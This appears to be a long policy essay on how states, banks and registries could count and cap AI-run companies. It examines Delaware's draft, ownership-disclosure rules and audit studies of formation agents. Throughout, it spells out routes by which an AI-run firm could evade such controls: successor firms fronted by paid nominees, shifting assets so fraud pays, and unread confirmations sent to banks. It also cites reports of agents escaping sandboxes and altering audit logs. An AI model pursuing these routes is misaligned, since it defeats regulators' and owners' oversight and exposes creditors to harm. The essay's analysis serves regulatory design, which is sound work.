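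A minimum capital requirement would slow multiplication too. With a minimum of $50,000, the parent firm in the earlier example, which had $10,000 to spare, couldn't finance even one AIC. Each AIC would also owe Delaware $1,000 a year in tax, far more than an Ohio LLC's single filing fee.

The draft also limits who can serve as an AIC's registered agent. The agent must already serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, keep a real office in Delaware and have a human officer, director or managing agent there during business hours. These rules would make it hard for an AI-run firm to set up its own registered agent and use it to receive legal papers for a string of successors.

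These controls apply only to firms that choose to become AICs, and the draft does not require AI-run firms to do so. Delaware could easily count the AICs, since each must have "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for in its name and declare in its founding certificate that an AI agent manages it. But an AI-run firm that found the capital requirement too heavy could register as an ordinary LLC in Delaware or anywhere else. Because the AIC form is optional and more difficult to use, it cannot by itself reduce the number of AI-run firms that register as LLCs.

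The balance would change if banks began to treat registered and unregistered AI-run firms differently. A bank might prefer an AI-run customer that a state committee had vetted, and turn away LLCs that seemed to be run by software but had not registered as AI-run. The register would then help banks limit the number of AI-run firms. It is equally possible that banks would refuse accounts to firms with "AIC" in their names, which would give AI-run firms a reason to stay unregistered.

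Delaware also has a financial reason to avoid a low limit. Companies pay the state more than $2 billion a year in fees and taxes, about a third of its revenue, according to Fasken, and Texas and Nevada have been luring some of them away. This is an example of the charter competition LoPucki describes. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the formation fees AICs could bring. But annual tax revenue from AICs would be modest at first. Even 100,000 of them would pay $100 million a year, about a twentieth of what Delaware already collects from companies.

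### Counting firms instead of AI systems

Arbel and colleagues propose a compulsory "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which is a more ambitious scheme than Delaware's. They want to settle what to count, which must be decided before any limit can be set.

In one hypothetical case, a household in 2030 asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later FBI agents arrive, because the household has been connecting through a defence contractor. The cheap agents no longer exist, and no company will acknowledge the agent that authorised the connection as its own. A court could count one actor, eighteen or some number in between, and would not know which to penalise.

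Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI system to a human who can answer for it, much as know-your-customer rules tie a payment to a person. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another, as actors with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that caused the harm. They think thin identity will not be enough, because agents increasingly make decisions that no person reviews. An owner who could not have prevented the harm may not deserve a penalty, and an agent that escapes the penalty has no reason to change.

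An A-corp would supply thin identity through its owners, who must be identifiable humans, and through a digital certificate. A contract or payment would count as the A-corp's act only if it carried the certificate. The owners would give the certificate to a senior AI manager, which could pass on narrower permissions to other agents. For example, a purchasing agent might be allowed to spend $500 on software but not to borrow.

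Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge by itself. Any agent with broad permissions can spend the A-corp's money on its own projects, so a manager that cares about its goals will give broad permissions only to agents that share those goals, and will keep checking on them. A-corps that choose badly will lose their resources and fail. The authors expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals, which would respond to fines and damages.

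For anyone trying to count AI-run firms, the main advantage of A-corps is that the number of agents in each one doesn't matter. An A-corp that used two agents on Monday and two thousand on Tuesday would still be one firm. A registry could count the A-corps, identify their human owners and enforce a cap per person. But it would have to decide how to treat shared ownership. If a hundred people each held one per cent of an A-corp, the firm might count towards everyone's cap or nobody's. Counting it towards nobody's would make the cap worthless, while counting it towards everyone's would give small investors a reason to avoid A-corps altogether.

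The prediction about selection should worry anyone who wants few such firms. Competition would remove A-corps whose agents worked at cross purposes, but not coherent ones with undesirable goals, such as a firm whose managers all agreed to found as many successors as possible. Human owners could stop such a firm if they watched it closely enough.

Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher, proposes a two-tier structure in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026). Humans control a holding company, which carries the ultimate liability. Beneath it are operating companies in which AI systems act, each restricted to a stated purpose. Brensing reports that a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

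Brensing starts from what legal scholars call responsibility gaps, where an AI system causes harm that can't fairly be blamed on its developer, operator or user. The usual solution is to ensure the law can always identify a responsible human. Brensing thinks this works only while that person has some control, and that naming a human becomes a formality once an AI system pursues goals by itself. This is a fair criticism of any scheme that relies on registrants, since someone who lends their passport to a firm they know nothing about is responsible for it in name only.

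He describes his proposal as a middle course between Bayern, who showed what the law permits, and LoPucki, who wanted to prohibit it. He also says beneficial-ownership laws answer some of LoPucki's worries. This has been less true in the United States since the 2025 exemption for domestic companies.

If the law required the two tiers, counting the firms would be simple. Each operating company would be listed under a holding company, and authorities could cap the number under each one. They would also have to cap the number of holding companies per person, or somebody who had reached the limit could form another. Every new operating company would need a human-controlled parent, so an existing one could not found an independent successor. By the standard used earlier for subsidiaries, a holding company that added operating companies would be growing, and only the creation of a new holding company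 could amount to reproduction.

Brensing wants these controls to loosen as AI systems earn trust, and he values the structure partly because people can reverse it. A government that adopted it to keep the number of AI-run firms low would be using it for a different purpose.

Brensing discusses a similar design by Okuno and Okuno, in which a master LLC administers an AI model and each use of the model belongs to a legally distinct "series" with its own assets and debts. This design could make counts of registered firms misleading, since one registered LLC might contain fifty series. A cap on the number of firms would have to treat each series as a separate firm to have much effect.

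In Argentina, President Javier Milei has promoted a bill as a way to allow companies that AI runs without people, but the bill reportedly requires a human administrator. If so, it is closer to the British and German rules on human directors than to his description. The requirement could let authorities count how many companies each administrator serves, but, as with nominee directors, it would limit AI-run firms only if the law also capped that number.

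### Whether an AI manager can fear punishment

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to AI-run companies because, he argues, the law deters corporate wrongdoing largely by threatening the people who run companies, and software cannot be imprisoned. Fasken sets out critics' broader argument that damages paid after the event are only one of several things that keep companies honest, and that an AIC would lose most of the others. A human director risks prison, dismissal and disgrace, and may also have a conscience or a professional code.

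Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the threat of losing them should influence it whether or not it feels anything. A competent agent would avoid a fraud that would probably cost the firm more than it brought in.

The reply works only as long as the firm has enough to lose, and a firm can reduce what it has to lose by founding successors. Suppose an AI-run firm has $50,000 and could gain $30,000 by fraud, with an even chance that a court would discover the fraud and award damages of $200,000 (all figures are invented). If the firm stays honest, it keeps $50,000. If it cheats, it ends up with either $80,000 or nothing, an average of $40,000, so it should stay honest. Now suppose it first transfers $40,000 to an independent successor. It then has $10,000 if it stays honest and an average of $20,000 if it cheats, so the same risk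 of damages no longer deters it.

A minimum capital requirement would partly solve this problem. If the firm in this example had to keep more than $30,000, honesty would again be the better choice. Delaware's draft is therefore better on this point than Ohio's LLC law, which sets no minimum. But Delaware's figure would need to reflect the harm an AIC could do, and a firm with access to other companies' systems can do far more harm than $50,000 would cover. Fasken reports that some have called for insurance or a parent-company guarantee, but the draft requires neither.

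The draft also tries to help courts decide cases that depend on intention, by presuming that an AI agent knows whatever it retains or can derive from its training and intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its acts. A plaintiff would not have to prove what, if anything, went on in the agent's mind. That makes it easier to win against the AIC, but the AIC still pays any damages out of its own funds.

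### Who would pay, and who would check

WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reported in September that David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez answered that Delaware wants to settle who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

The draft supports both of them to some extent. It settles who pays. The AIC does, and its owner doesn't, unless the owner used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it operate in ways the owner knew or should have known were outside its purpose. But the draft protects owners more than ordinary LLC law tends to. Courts sometimes make an owner pay because a company was merely the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. The draft rules out owner liability on those grounds alone if the AIC was adequately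 capitalised at the time.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous for the reasons given, according to TechSpot. Frank Burns, a Democrat in Delaware's House of Representatives, told Delaware Public Media that the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models. A generous shield might also increase the number of applications, even if no AI system tried to create successors, because an owner who could lose no more than the capital in each AIC would have a reason to divide a risky business among several of them.

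Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia raised a different objection with WHYY. He saw no overall plan for dealing with the harm that AI-governed companies might cause, and too little information about whom the committee would admit. The draft gives the committee wide discretion, so he is right that the text doesn't show how strict it would be. The draft does require applicants to explain in advance how they will meet their obligations if officials stop the test, and a dissolved AIC must pay its creditors before its owner receives anything. Neither requirement helps if the damage exceeds the company's assets.

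"Sandbox" became an unfortunate name for Delaware's proposal after reports that AI agents had broken out of test environments. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee that worked on the proposal, told WHYY that those incidents involved sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware's sandbox is a set of supervised legal rules. He compared the computing environments to a firewall and the legal rules to a fire code, and said nobody scraps the code because a fire got through a wall.

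The comparison is clever but incomplete, because Delaware's rules rely on technical controls in at least two places. The applicant must be able to shut its agent down, and the agent must keep the record of its own actions. Fasken notes that in recent incidents AI agents manipulated records and audit logs. An inspector who read only the log of such an agent would be relying on a record the agent may have altered. Bank statements and trading partners' records would be better evidence, and the draft also lets the Secretary of State demand other records from the owner.

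Some early supporters have become more cautious. When the resolution for the sandbox passed, State Senator Stephanie Hansen said in Delaware News that it would put Delaware ahead of other states. By September 2026 she was telling WHYY that the incidents gave her "a lot of pause". Governor Matt Meyer still supported the sandbox, saying on a call-in programme that the technology was coming anyway and that the state should regulate it loosely within a confined space.

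### Congress's questions to Delaware

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Meyer about the proposal. He feared that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless conduct. He also warned of "regulatory capture", in which undisclosed interests would shape the rules to lock out competitors, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including conversations with consultants and internal AI chat logs, by 9 November.

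The suspicion has some basis. Norm Ai, a legal AI company, leads the partnership to develop the framework, and Delaware Public Media found that the state paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. That is a small sum, and Nay doesn't sit on the subcommittee. John Mark Zeberkiewicz of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger drafted the bill. The firm told WHYY that practising lawyers have always helped write Delaware's company statutes and that legislators make the decisions.

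Griffith, who serves on the subcommittee, said it had worked separately from the Secretary of State and spent much of its time on protecting Delaware residents. In his first answer, Meyer complained that a Kentucky congressman had written to him days before an election, and said the state would wait until the political situation was calmer.

Comer's complaint about secrecy applies to the proposed trial as well as the drafting. Applications and participants' reports would not be public records. The committee would have to publish a final report, but only after the last test had ended. Outsiders could use the registry to count AICs and read their stated purposes, but could learn little about what the firms had done.

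The inquiry may not continue in its present form. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, so the committee will have a new chair in January. Many incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, though not necessarily this proposal. The letter matters more for the possibility, mentioned by TechSpot, of federal legislation to restrict state initiatives on AI. Congress could set one rule for AI-run companies in every state, removing the incentive to shop among states. Burns thinks only federal control of company law could end Delaware's business of registering companies.

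### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

Other states have refused more generally. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would do the same and also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

A law against AI personhood has little effect on AI-run firms because, as Bayern argues, the legal person is the company, not the software. Supporters of Delaware's draft could make the same argument. The draft gives the company the power to own assets and file lawsuits, although some press accounts describe the AI agent as having those powers. The draft counts an AI agent as a "person" only where that word refers to the manager.

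Ohio's bill would go further because it would stop Ohio LLCs from appointing an AI agent as manager. An LLC could still appoint a human who approved whatever the agent recommended, so the ban would in effect require a human registrant without returning decisions to humans.

An Ohio ban on AI managers might not apply to a Delaware AIC that did business in Ohio, because of the internal affairs doctrine. Ohio could try to make an exception to the doctrine for AI managers, or refuse to let AICs register for business there. Even for its own companies, Ohio would need some way to find out who was in charge, since the articles of organization need not reveal this.

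## Whom ownership and identity rules record when an AI system runs the firm

Ohio's registry cannot tell who is in charge of a company, but a bank has to ask who owns and controls a company before opening an account for it. Many countries also make companies report this information to a register. These rules come largely from the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. FATF had in mind people who hide behind companies, but an AI-run firm can have an owner who is openly identified and makes none of the firm's decisions.

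### The test for a beneficial owner

In 2022 FATF tightened its standard, which requires countries to give their authorities access to "adequate, accurate and up-to-date information" on the true owners of companies. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* followed in 2023. To identify the person behind a corporate customer, a bank works through a series of steps in order and stops when one identifies a person and leaves no serious doubt.

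The bank first looks for each natural person whose ownership stake is large enough to give control. FATF offers 25 per cent as an example threshold. If another company holds the stake, the bank identifies the people who own that company. Someone who owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns half of a translation agency has an indirect stake in the agency of 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent, which is above the threshold. If they owned 40 per cent of the holding company, their indirect stake would be 20 per cent, which is below the threshold.

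If the bank cannot identify anyone through ownership, or doubts that the owners are in control, it looks for people who control the firm by other means, such as a lender with the right to replace the management or a small shareholder with a contractual veto. If that search fails too, the bank names the senior managing official, such as the chief executive, who need not own any of the firm. This fallback gives the authorities a person to question. Nigeria's central bank has adopted the same sequence, which Mondaq's *Regulatory Update CBN Guidance on Ultimate Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* describes as a "three-step cascade".

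Every step accepts only natural persons, so software can't be recorded as controlling a firm, even if it chooses all the firm's customers and sets all its prices. A person who can rewrite the software's instructions might count as having control. If a developer owns no shares in the translation agency but keeps the only password to its prompts, he can redirect the business overnight, much as a lender with the right to replace the management can. FATF's standards don't mention prompts, so a bank would have to learn that the prompts determine how the business runs, and then conclude by itself that the developer has control.

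American banks use a different version with two parts, and both always apply. The ownership part covers each individual with 25 per cent or more of the equity. The control part covers "a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct" the customer, such as a chief executive or chief financial officer, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the manual that American bank examiners use. If nobody owns a quarter of the company, the bank records nobody under ownership, and it can never record more than four people there, as Haynes Boone's *New FinCEN Rules* points out. An American bank therefore records between one and five names. Because it always asks who manages the company, rather than only at the end of a sequence, its version ought to be better at detecting that nobody does.

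### What a bank must do for a corporate customer

A bank first identifies the people who meet the test, by collecting the personal details that Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) lists for American banks. It then verifies those details, for example against a passport or a credit file.

A bank that checks Ruth's passport verifies that she exists and is the person applying, but not that she owns the company. The National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* draws the same distinction, citing the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), the rule that introduced these duties, lets the bank rely on what the customer tells it about ownership unless it knows of facts that would "reasonably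 call into question" that information.

The bank must also know roughly what the company does and what payments to expect, so that it can build a risk profile. It then monitors the account for suspicious transactions and updates its information as the risk requires. Under FATF's standards, a bank that can't complete its checks should refuse the account or end the relationship, and should consider reporting the customer. American rules require banks to have written procedures for deciding when to refuse or close an account.

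If a bank discovers that software runs a firm, it will probably do so while learning about the business or monitoring the account. Suppose the translation agency takes in $40,000 a month, has no payroll or office, and sends a large share of its revenue to an AI provider. A curious compliance officer could guess that software runs it. But a freelancer who uses AI tools heavily and pays herself through withdrawals would have similar bank statements. The bank also has no particular reason to investigate, because its duty is to look for financial crime, and translating contracts with software isn't a crime.

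### One firm with different owners

Suppose AI agents run the agency in Ohio. They quote prices, accept work and pay the bills. A holding company owns the agency, and Ruth, a retired dentist, owns all of the holding company but takes no part in decisions.

FATF's test identifies Ruth at its first step and ends there. An American bank would also identify her, because FinCEN guidance on customers with corporate owners directs the bank to the individuals who are the beneficial owners. The bank also needs a control person, who would probably be Ruth again, because as sole owner she can replace the agents or close the business. The record is accurate, since Ruth can take the profits and a court can find her, but it doesn't show whether she or the agents translate the documents.

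If ten friends each own 10 per cent of the agency, none of them reaches the threshold, and perhaps none has control by other means. The bank then falls back on the senior managing official or, in America, the control person. The agency has no chief executive, so the friends have to give one of themselves a title. If that friend does nothing else, it is doubtful that he has "significant responsibility" for anything, and an honest applicant might admit as much. That admission is the American test's best chance of exposing an AI-run firm. Unfortunately, the agency would probably lose its account by making it, and giving someone a title is easy.

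When a nominee is involved, the answer depends on whom the nominee is acting for. Suppose Ruth pays Paul $500 to pose as the owner of the holding company. She is still the beneficial owner, and under the rules the agency should name her. But if Paul claims the shares as his own, the bank will check his genuine passport and record him instead of Ruth.

Suppose instead that the agency itself founds a patent-translation firm and pays Paul to hold the shares on its behalf. The chain of ownership runs from Paul to the agency, then to the holding company, and then to Ruth. The correct record would name Ruth as the firm's beneficial owner, even though she may never have heard of it.

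The agency might also give up every claim to the patent firm, making Paul its real owner rather than a nominee, free to empty the account whenever he likes. The patent firm would then be an independent successor firm, the clearest case of a firm reproducing. The bank would accurately record Paul as the owner, although he neither thought of the business nor runs it, and its record would contain nothing about the agency.

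Finally, suppose nobody owns the agency, as in the memberless companies that Bayern describes. An American bank would record no owners, as it did for the ten friends, so you couldn't tell from its list of owners whether a company had many small owners or none. The bank would still require a control person, and an honest applicant might not have one. Two companies that own each other present the same difficulty, because tracing their ownership never leads to a human.

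| Who owns the agency or its successor | Whom FATF's test finds | Whom an American bank records | Sign that software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, through a holding company | Ruth | Ruth as owner, and probably as control person | None |
| Ten people with 10 per cent each | The senior managing official, unless somebody has control by other means | One control person | Only if nobody will claim the role |
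| Ruth, behind a nominee who lies | The nominee, wrongly | The nominee, wrongly | None |
| A registrant who really owns an independent successor | The registrant | The registrant | None |
| Nobody | The senior managing official, if there is one | One control person, if there is one | An empty role, if the applicant is honest |

A rule that requires identifying a natural person can reveal that software runs a firm only when no person is found, and the firm can prevent that by hiring one. The rule is therefore a poor way to detect AI-run firms, but it may still slow their spread, since each new firm must present a person whose documents pass a check.

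### American law in December 2026

Two sets of federal rules deal with beneficial owners. The Treasury has now almost abolished the set that required companies to report their beneficial owners to it. The rules on what banks ask their customers remain in force.

Congress created the reporting duty in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) required companies to identify their beneficial owners and the "company applicants", the individuals who had filed the papers to create them. No other American rule has come as close to a national record of who founds companies. The record would have been of limited use for AI-run firms, because an applicant had to be an individual. If an AI agent had prepared the filing through a formation service, the report would have named a human at the service or the customer who gave the order,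 not the agent or the firm that had deployed it.

In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners (*Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension*, 2025). A final rule made the exemption permanent and took effect on publication, on 14 August 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). Foreign companies that register to do business in America must still report their foreign owners, but they no longer have to report Americans, including those who helped them register (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

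The states suing over the rule say it cut the number of reporting companies from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*. They also argue that the foreign companies still covered can avoid reporting by setting up an American subsidiary. An AI-run firm abroad that wanted an American successor could likewise avoid the Treasury's register with only a $99 filing in Ohio.

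FinCEN also plans to delete the information Americans have already reported, with a deadline of February 2027, according to the National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. The database would have helped measure how many companies each person owned or filed for before AI agents began to form them. A later government could collect new reports but could not easily reconstruct that baseline.

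The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Act itself in December 2025, rejecting claims that it exceeded Congress's power over commerce and violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reports that it turned down a second petition the same day. Three weeks later, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemptions and stop the deletion. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) accuses FinCEN of making the law "nearly useless" by exempting 99.9 per cent of businesses.

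A pending lawsuit doesn't restore the duty to report. In *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026), the law firm Dickinson Wright thinks the case at least puts in question whether FinCEN can reverse most of an Act of Congress, and that the current Congress is unlikely to amend the Act before its term ends in January 2027. A future administration could also bring reporting back without new legislation, as the National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* notes, and could do so for particular categories of company. That would be the simplest federal route to a register of AI-run firms, if the Treasury could define which firms count as AI-run.

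Banks' duties have changed much less. Federal rules still require banks to keep written procedures for identifying and verifying the beneficial owners of companies (eCFR, *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*). The same requirement covers securities brokers, mutual funds and some futures firms. In June 2026 FinCEN (2026) and the banking regulators proposed customer-identification programmes for issuers of payment stablecoins, digital tokens that people use as money.

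Until 13 February 2026, a bank had to identify a company's owners each time the company opened another account. An order described in FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) lifted this requirement. A bank must now identify the owners when a company opens its first account there, when the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on earlier answers, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it.

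The order has little effect on the founding of successor firms, because each new company is a new customer whose first account still triggers the check. It matters more for later changes in ownership. Suppose Paul owns the patent firm when it opens its account, and a year later transfers his shares to someone else or leaves the company without any members. The firm could then open a second and third account at the same bank without anyone asking who owns it. The bank must still update its information according to risk, but a quiet firm that pays its bills may seem very low risk.

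FinCEN proposed on 17 November to add this relief to the regulation, along with several other changes. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) stresses that the proposal isn't in force. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, and a final rule would take effect 90 days after publication.

Two of the changes would affect how much a human has to do. Banks could take ownership information from outside suppliers, but the individual opening a company's first account would have to certify that it was accurate to the best of their knowledge. A formation service could therefore assemble everything and leave the human a single declaration to approve. For later reviews, the bank could rely on the information it already had if a representative of the customer confirmed, orally or in writing, that nothing had changed. An AI agent that handles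 a firm's correspondence could send this confirmation, and the bank might not realise that no human had read the question.

The proposal would also let banks ask for additional information when they see signs of risk. FinCEN is thinking of immigration status and permission to work, but the wording covers other risk indicators, and a bank could presumably use it to ask whether software runs the business. Crowell & Moring warn that banks that ask about immigration could face discrimination claims, a risk that asking about software would not carry.

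Banks could choose whether to ask about AI management, though. Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a banking regulator, welcomed the proposal because it gives banks more flexibility (FDIC, 2026). Since a firm needs only one bank to accept it, the question would do little to reduce the number of successor firms if only half the banks asked it.

### Britain and the European Union

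Britain's company registry collects more information about people than any American state's does. Companies must report their "people with significant control", who include anyone with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, anyone who can appoint or remove most of the board, and anyone else with significant influence or control. Companies House runs the register, which the public can search for free. A company with no such person must say so.

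Until recently Companies House published these names without checking them. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave it powers to demand proof of identity, and since 18 November 2025 new directors have had to verify theirs before taking up the role. Existing directors had a twelve-month transition period. People with significant control also have to verify their identity. Both groups can use a government website or have an authorised formation agent or accountant do the check.

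Like a bank's checks, British identity verification confirms who a director is but not whether that person actually directs the company. It does make inventing a director much harder than it was. Each verified person also receives a personal code and uses it for every company in which he or she has a role, so Companies House could count each person's companies with little extra effort. It has no reason to do so at present, because British law sets no general maximum on the number of companies per person.

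The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, will apply from 10 July 2027. Until then, national laws based on earlier directives continue to govern banks and registers. The regulation sets the ownership threshold at 25 per cent or more and lets the European Commission lower it for higher-risk categories of company. It also requires banks and companies to look for control by other means even when they have already found an owner. A developer who could rewrite the agency's prompts would be more likely to appear beside Ruth in a European record than in an American one.

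The new regulation also covers companies that can't identify a beneficial owner. They must say so, explain why and list their senior managers separately. The ten friends and the memberless company would therefore have to give different explanations. Nominee shareholders and directors will have to disclose whom they act for. These rules improve on the American form, but they rely on honest answers, and none of them requires a company to say that software manages it.

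Outsiders can see less of the European registers than of the British one. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened them to everyone, because the rule interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering and people about to do business with the company. Member states had until July 2026 to write this into law. A supplier could probably look up the patent firm before signing a contract with it, but a researcher who wanted to count AI-run firms, without suspecting them of any crime, might find it harder to show a legitimate interest.

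### What registers would have to add

No American, British or European register was designed to track how firms multiply. A government that wanted to limit the number of AI-run firms would need to know which firms are run by AI, which firm founded which, how many each human owns or controls, and perhaps which AI agents they use.

The simplest addition is a declaration that AI systems manage the company. Delaware's proposed company form would include one, but only for firms that choose that form. A general version might put a question on every formation document and bank application. The question would need more careful wording than "Is this company run by AI?", because AI can manage a company to varying degrees and almost any business could honestly answer no. A registry might instead ask who has to approve a payment of more than $1,000, and whether that person has refused one in the past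 year; Ruth would have to answer that nobody approves them.

The strongest objection is that the burden would fall only on honest firms. If banks treated a declared AI-run firm as a risky customer, Ruth would have good reason to approve one payment a month and call herself the manager. A firm that planned to found fifty successors would lie, and an official would struggle to prove it, because a person who approves whatever an agent recommends leaves the same records as one who makes the decisions.

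Supporters could answer that a false declaration would itself give a bank a reason to close the account and a prosecutor a charge to bring, without proof that the firm had done other harm. False statements on tax and customs forms already work this way. But the prosecutor would need a human to charge, and the person who signed may know very little about the firm. A declaration would therefore be most useful for statistics, and for catching firms that had already attracted attention.

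A record of which firm founded which would help more in tracking how AI-run firms multiply. The 2022 rule shows that a registry can collect facts about a company's founding as well as its ownership, but the "company applicant" it recorded was the person who filed. To trace which firm founded another, a registry would also have to ask which existing company devised the business, supplied its prompts and provided its first money. In the example of the patent firm, the translation agency did all three.

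Critics could fairly object that the agency can hide its part by using a human intermediary. It can give Paul $5,000 and a business plan and let him found the firm in his own name. Paul might believe the idea was his. The question would also cover thousands of ordinary spin-offs and franchises, in which one firm supplies another with its methods and nobody worries about descent.

Money would be easier to trace than ideas. A bank sees where a new account's first deposit comes from, and if it had to report the sender's tax number, authorities could link the patent firm to the agency without relying on anyone's description of who did what. The agency could still hide the link by sending the money through Paul, but it would have to trust him with it, and some people in his position would keep it. The reporting requirement would therefore make founding each firm somewhat riskier, even when it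 failed to reveal the connection.

Identifiers for AI agents are the most ambitious addition. Each agent acting for a company would have a digital credential, much as in the registration schemes of Hadfield and of Arbel and colleagues, and banks and registries would record the credential alongside the human names. If the same credential appeared in applications from thirty companies, each with a different owner, a bank would have good reason to ask what connected them. Beneficial-ownership registers and passport checks cannot provide this evidence.

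An agent has nothing like a face or a fingerprint to identify it. A parent firm can copy an agent's prompts into a new agent and get a new credential, and two unrelated firms may use identical agents from one supplier. The issuer of credentials would have to decide whether a copy with one altered sentence was the same agent. If anyone could get credentials freely, the thirty companies would use thirty of them. If the issuer tied each credential to a verified human or a registered company, a firm could get around the scheme by recruiting more people or forming more companies, which are the weaknesses the scheme was supposed to fix. Suppliers of AI models might do better, since they can see which accounts send the same prompts, but they would have to inspect what their customers write.

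A count of firms per human requires the least new information. Britain could start one almost immediately using its personal codes, and the IRS could keep one too. Each American bank has records only of its own customers, but a shared index could combine them. The count would have to include control persons as well as owners. Otherwise the ten friends could each take 10 per cent of any number of new agencies without raising anyone's total. The count would also need updating when people left, and American banks now collect that information less often.

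The strongest objection to this count is that it only measures names. Once a government set a limit on the count, people who owned no companies could sell the use of their names. The buyers would include AI-run firms and ordinary fraudsters, and the sellers would tend to be people who badly needed the money and didn't understand the risks well. The government might end up with an orderly register in which thousands of students and pensioners each own three companies they know little about.

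That is a serious drawback, and a low limit would make it worse by requiring more sellers. But unlike the other additions, the count doesn't depend on honest declarations about AI or on an official's view of who founded a firm, and if it failed, there would be some evidence. If the number of first-time owners rose sharply after the limit took effect, and many of them listed the same formation agent or source of funds, investigators would know where to start.

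## How formation agents, registries and banks perform when tested

Rules that require a human owner slow AI-run firms only if somebody applies them. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman have spent more than a decade testing whether formation agents and banks do. They ask thousands of these providers for a company or an account and record which documents each one demands. The supposed customers were all human, but the replies help to estimate p, the chance that a given provider accepts a given applicant. The earlier calculations used invented values for p.

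### Asking formation agents for a company

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman report sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 formation agents in 182 countries. They sent them between March 2011 and July 2012, according to the *Appendices* to their 2014 book. Each email came from a fictitious consultant who wanted a company to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents he had to supply. If an agent's answer didn't mention documents, the researchers wrote again to ask.

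The researchers varied the consultant's background. In the baseline emails, he came from one of eight rich countries with little perceived corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In others, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement, which ought to have suggested corruption. In a third version, meant to suggest terrorist financing, he was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Some emails cited the international rules on identification or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the emails to agents at random, so a consistent difference in the replies should be due to the emails' wording.

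Under the international standard, an agent should ask for a certified copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport. Agents offered a company on easier terms than that in 48 per cent of replies, and without asking for any identity document in 22 per cent.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with a pool of more than 6,000 agents and about 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. Its percentages are shares of all emails sent and don't add up to exactly 100.

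| Outcome | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer, with certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer, with weaker ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer, with no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| All offers (sum of the three rows above) | 28.6% | 24.7% |

The value of p depends on which offers the applicant can use. Suppose an AI-run firm has recruited Paul, who has a genuine passport and will lend his name to a successor firm. With him, the firm can use any of the three kinds of offer, so p is about 0.25 in the second round. A firm with no human to present can use only the offers that require no ID, so its p is about 0.10. By the formula for repeated tries, ten emails would produce at least one usable offer about 94 per cent of the time with Paul and 65 per cent of the time without him.

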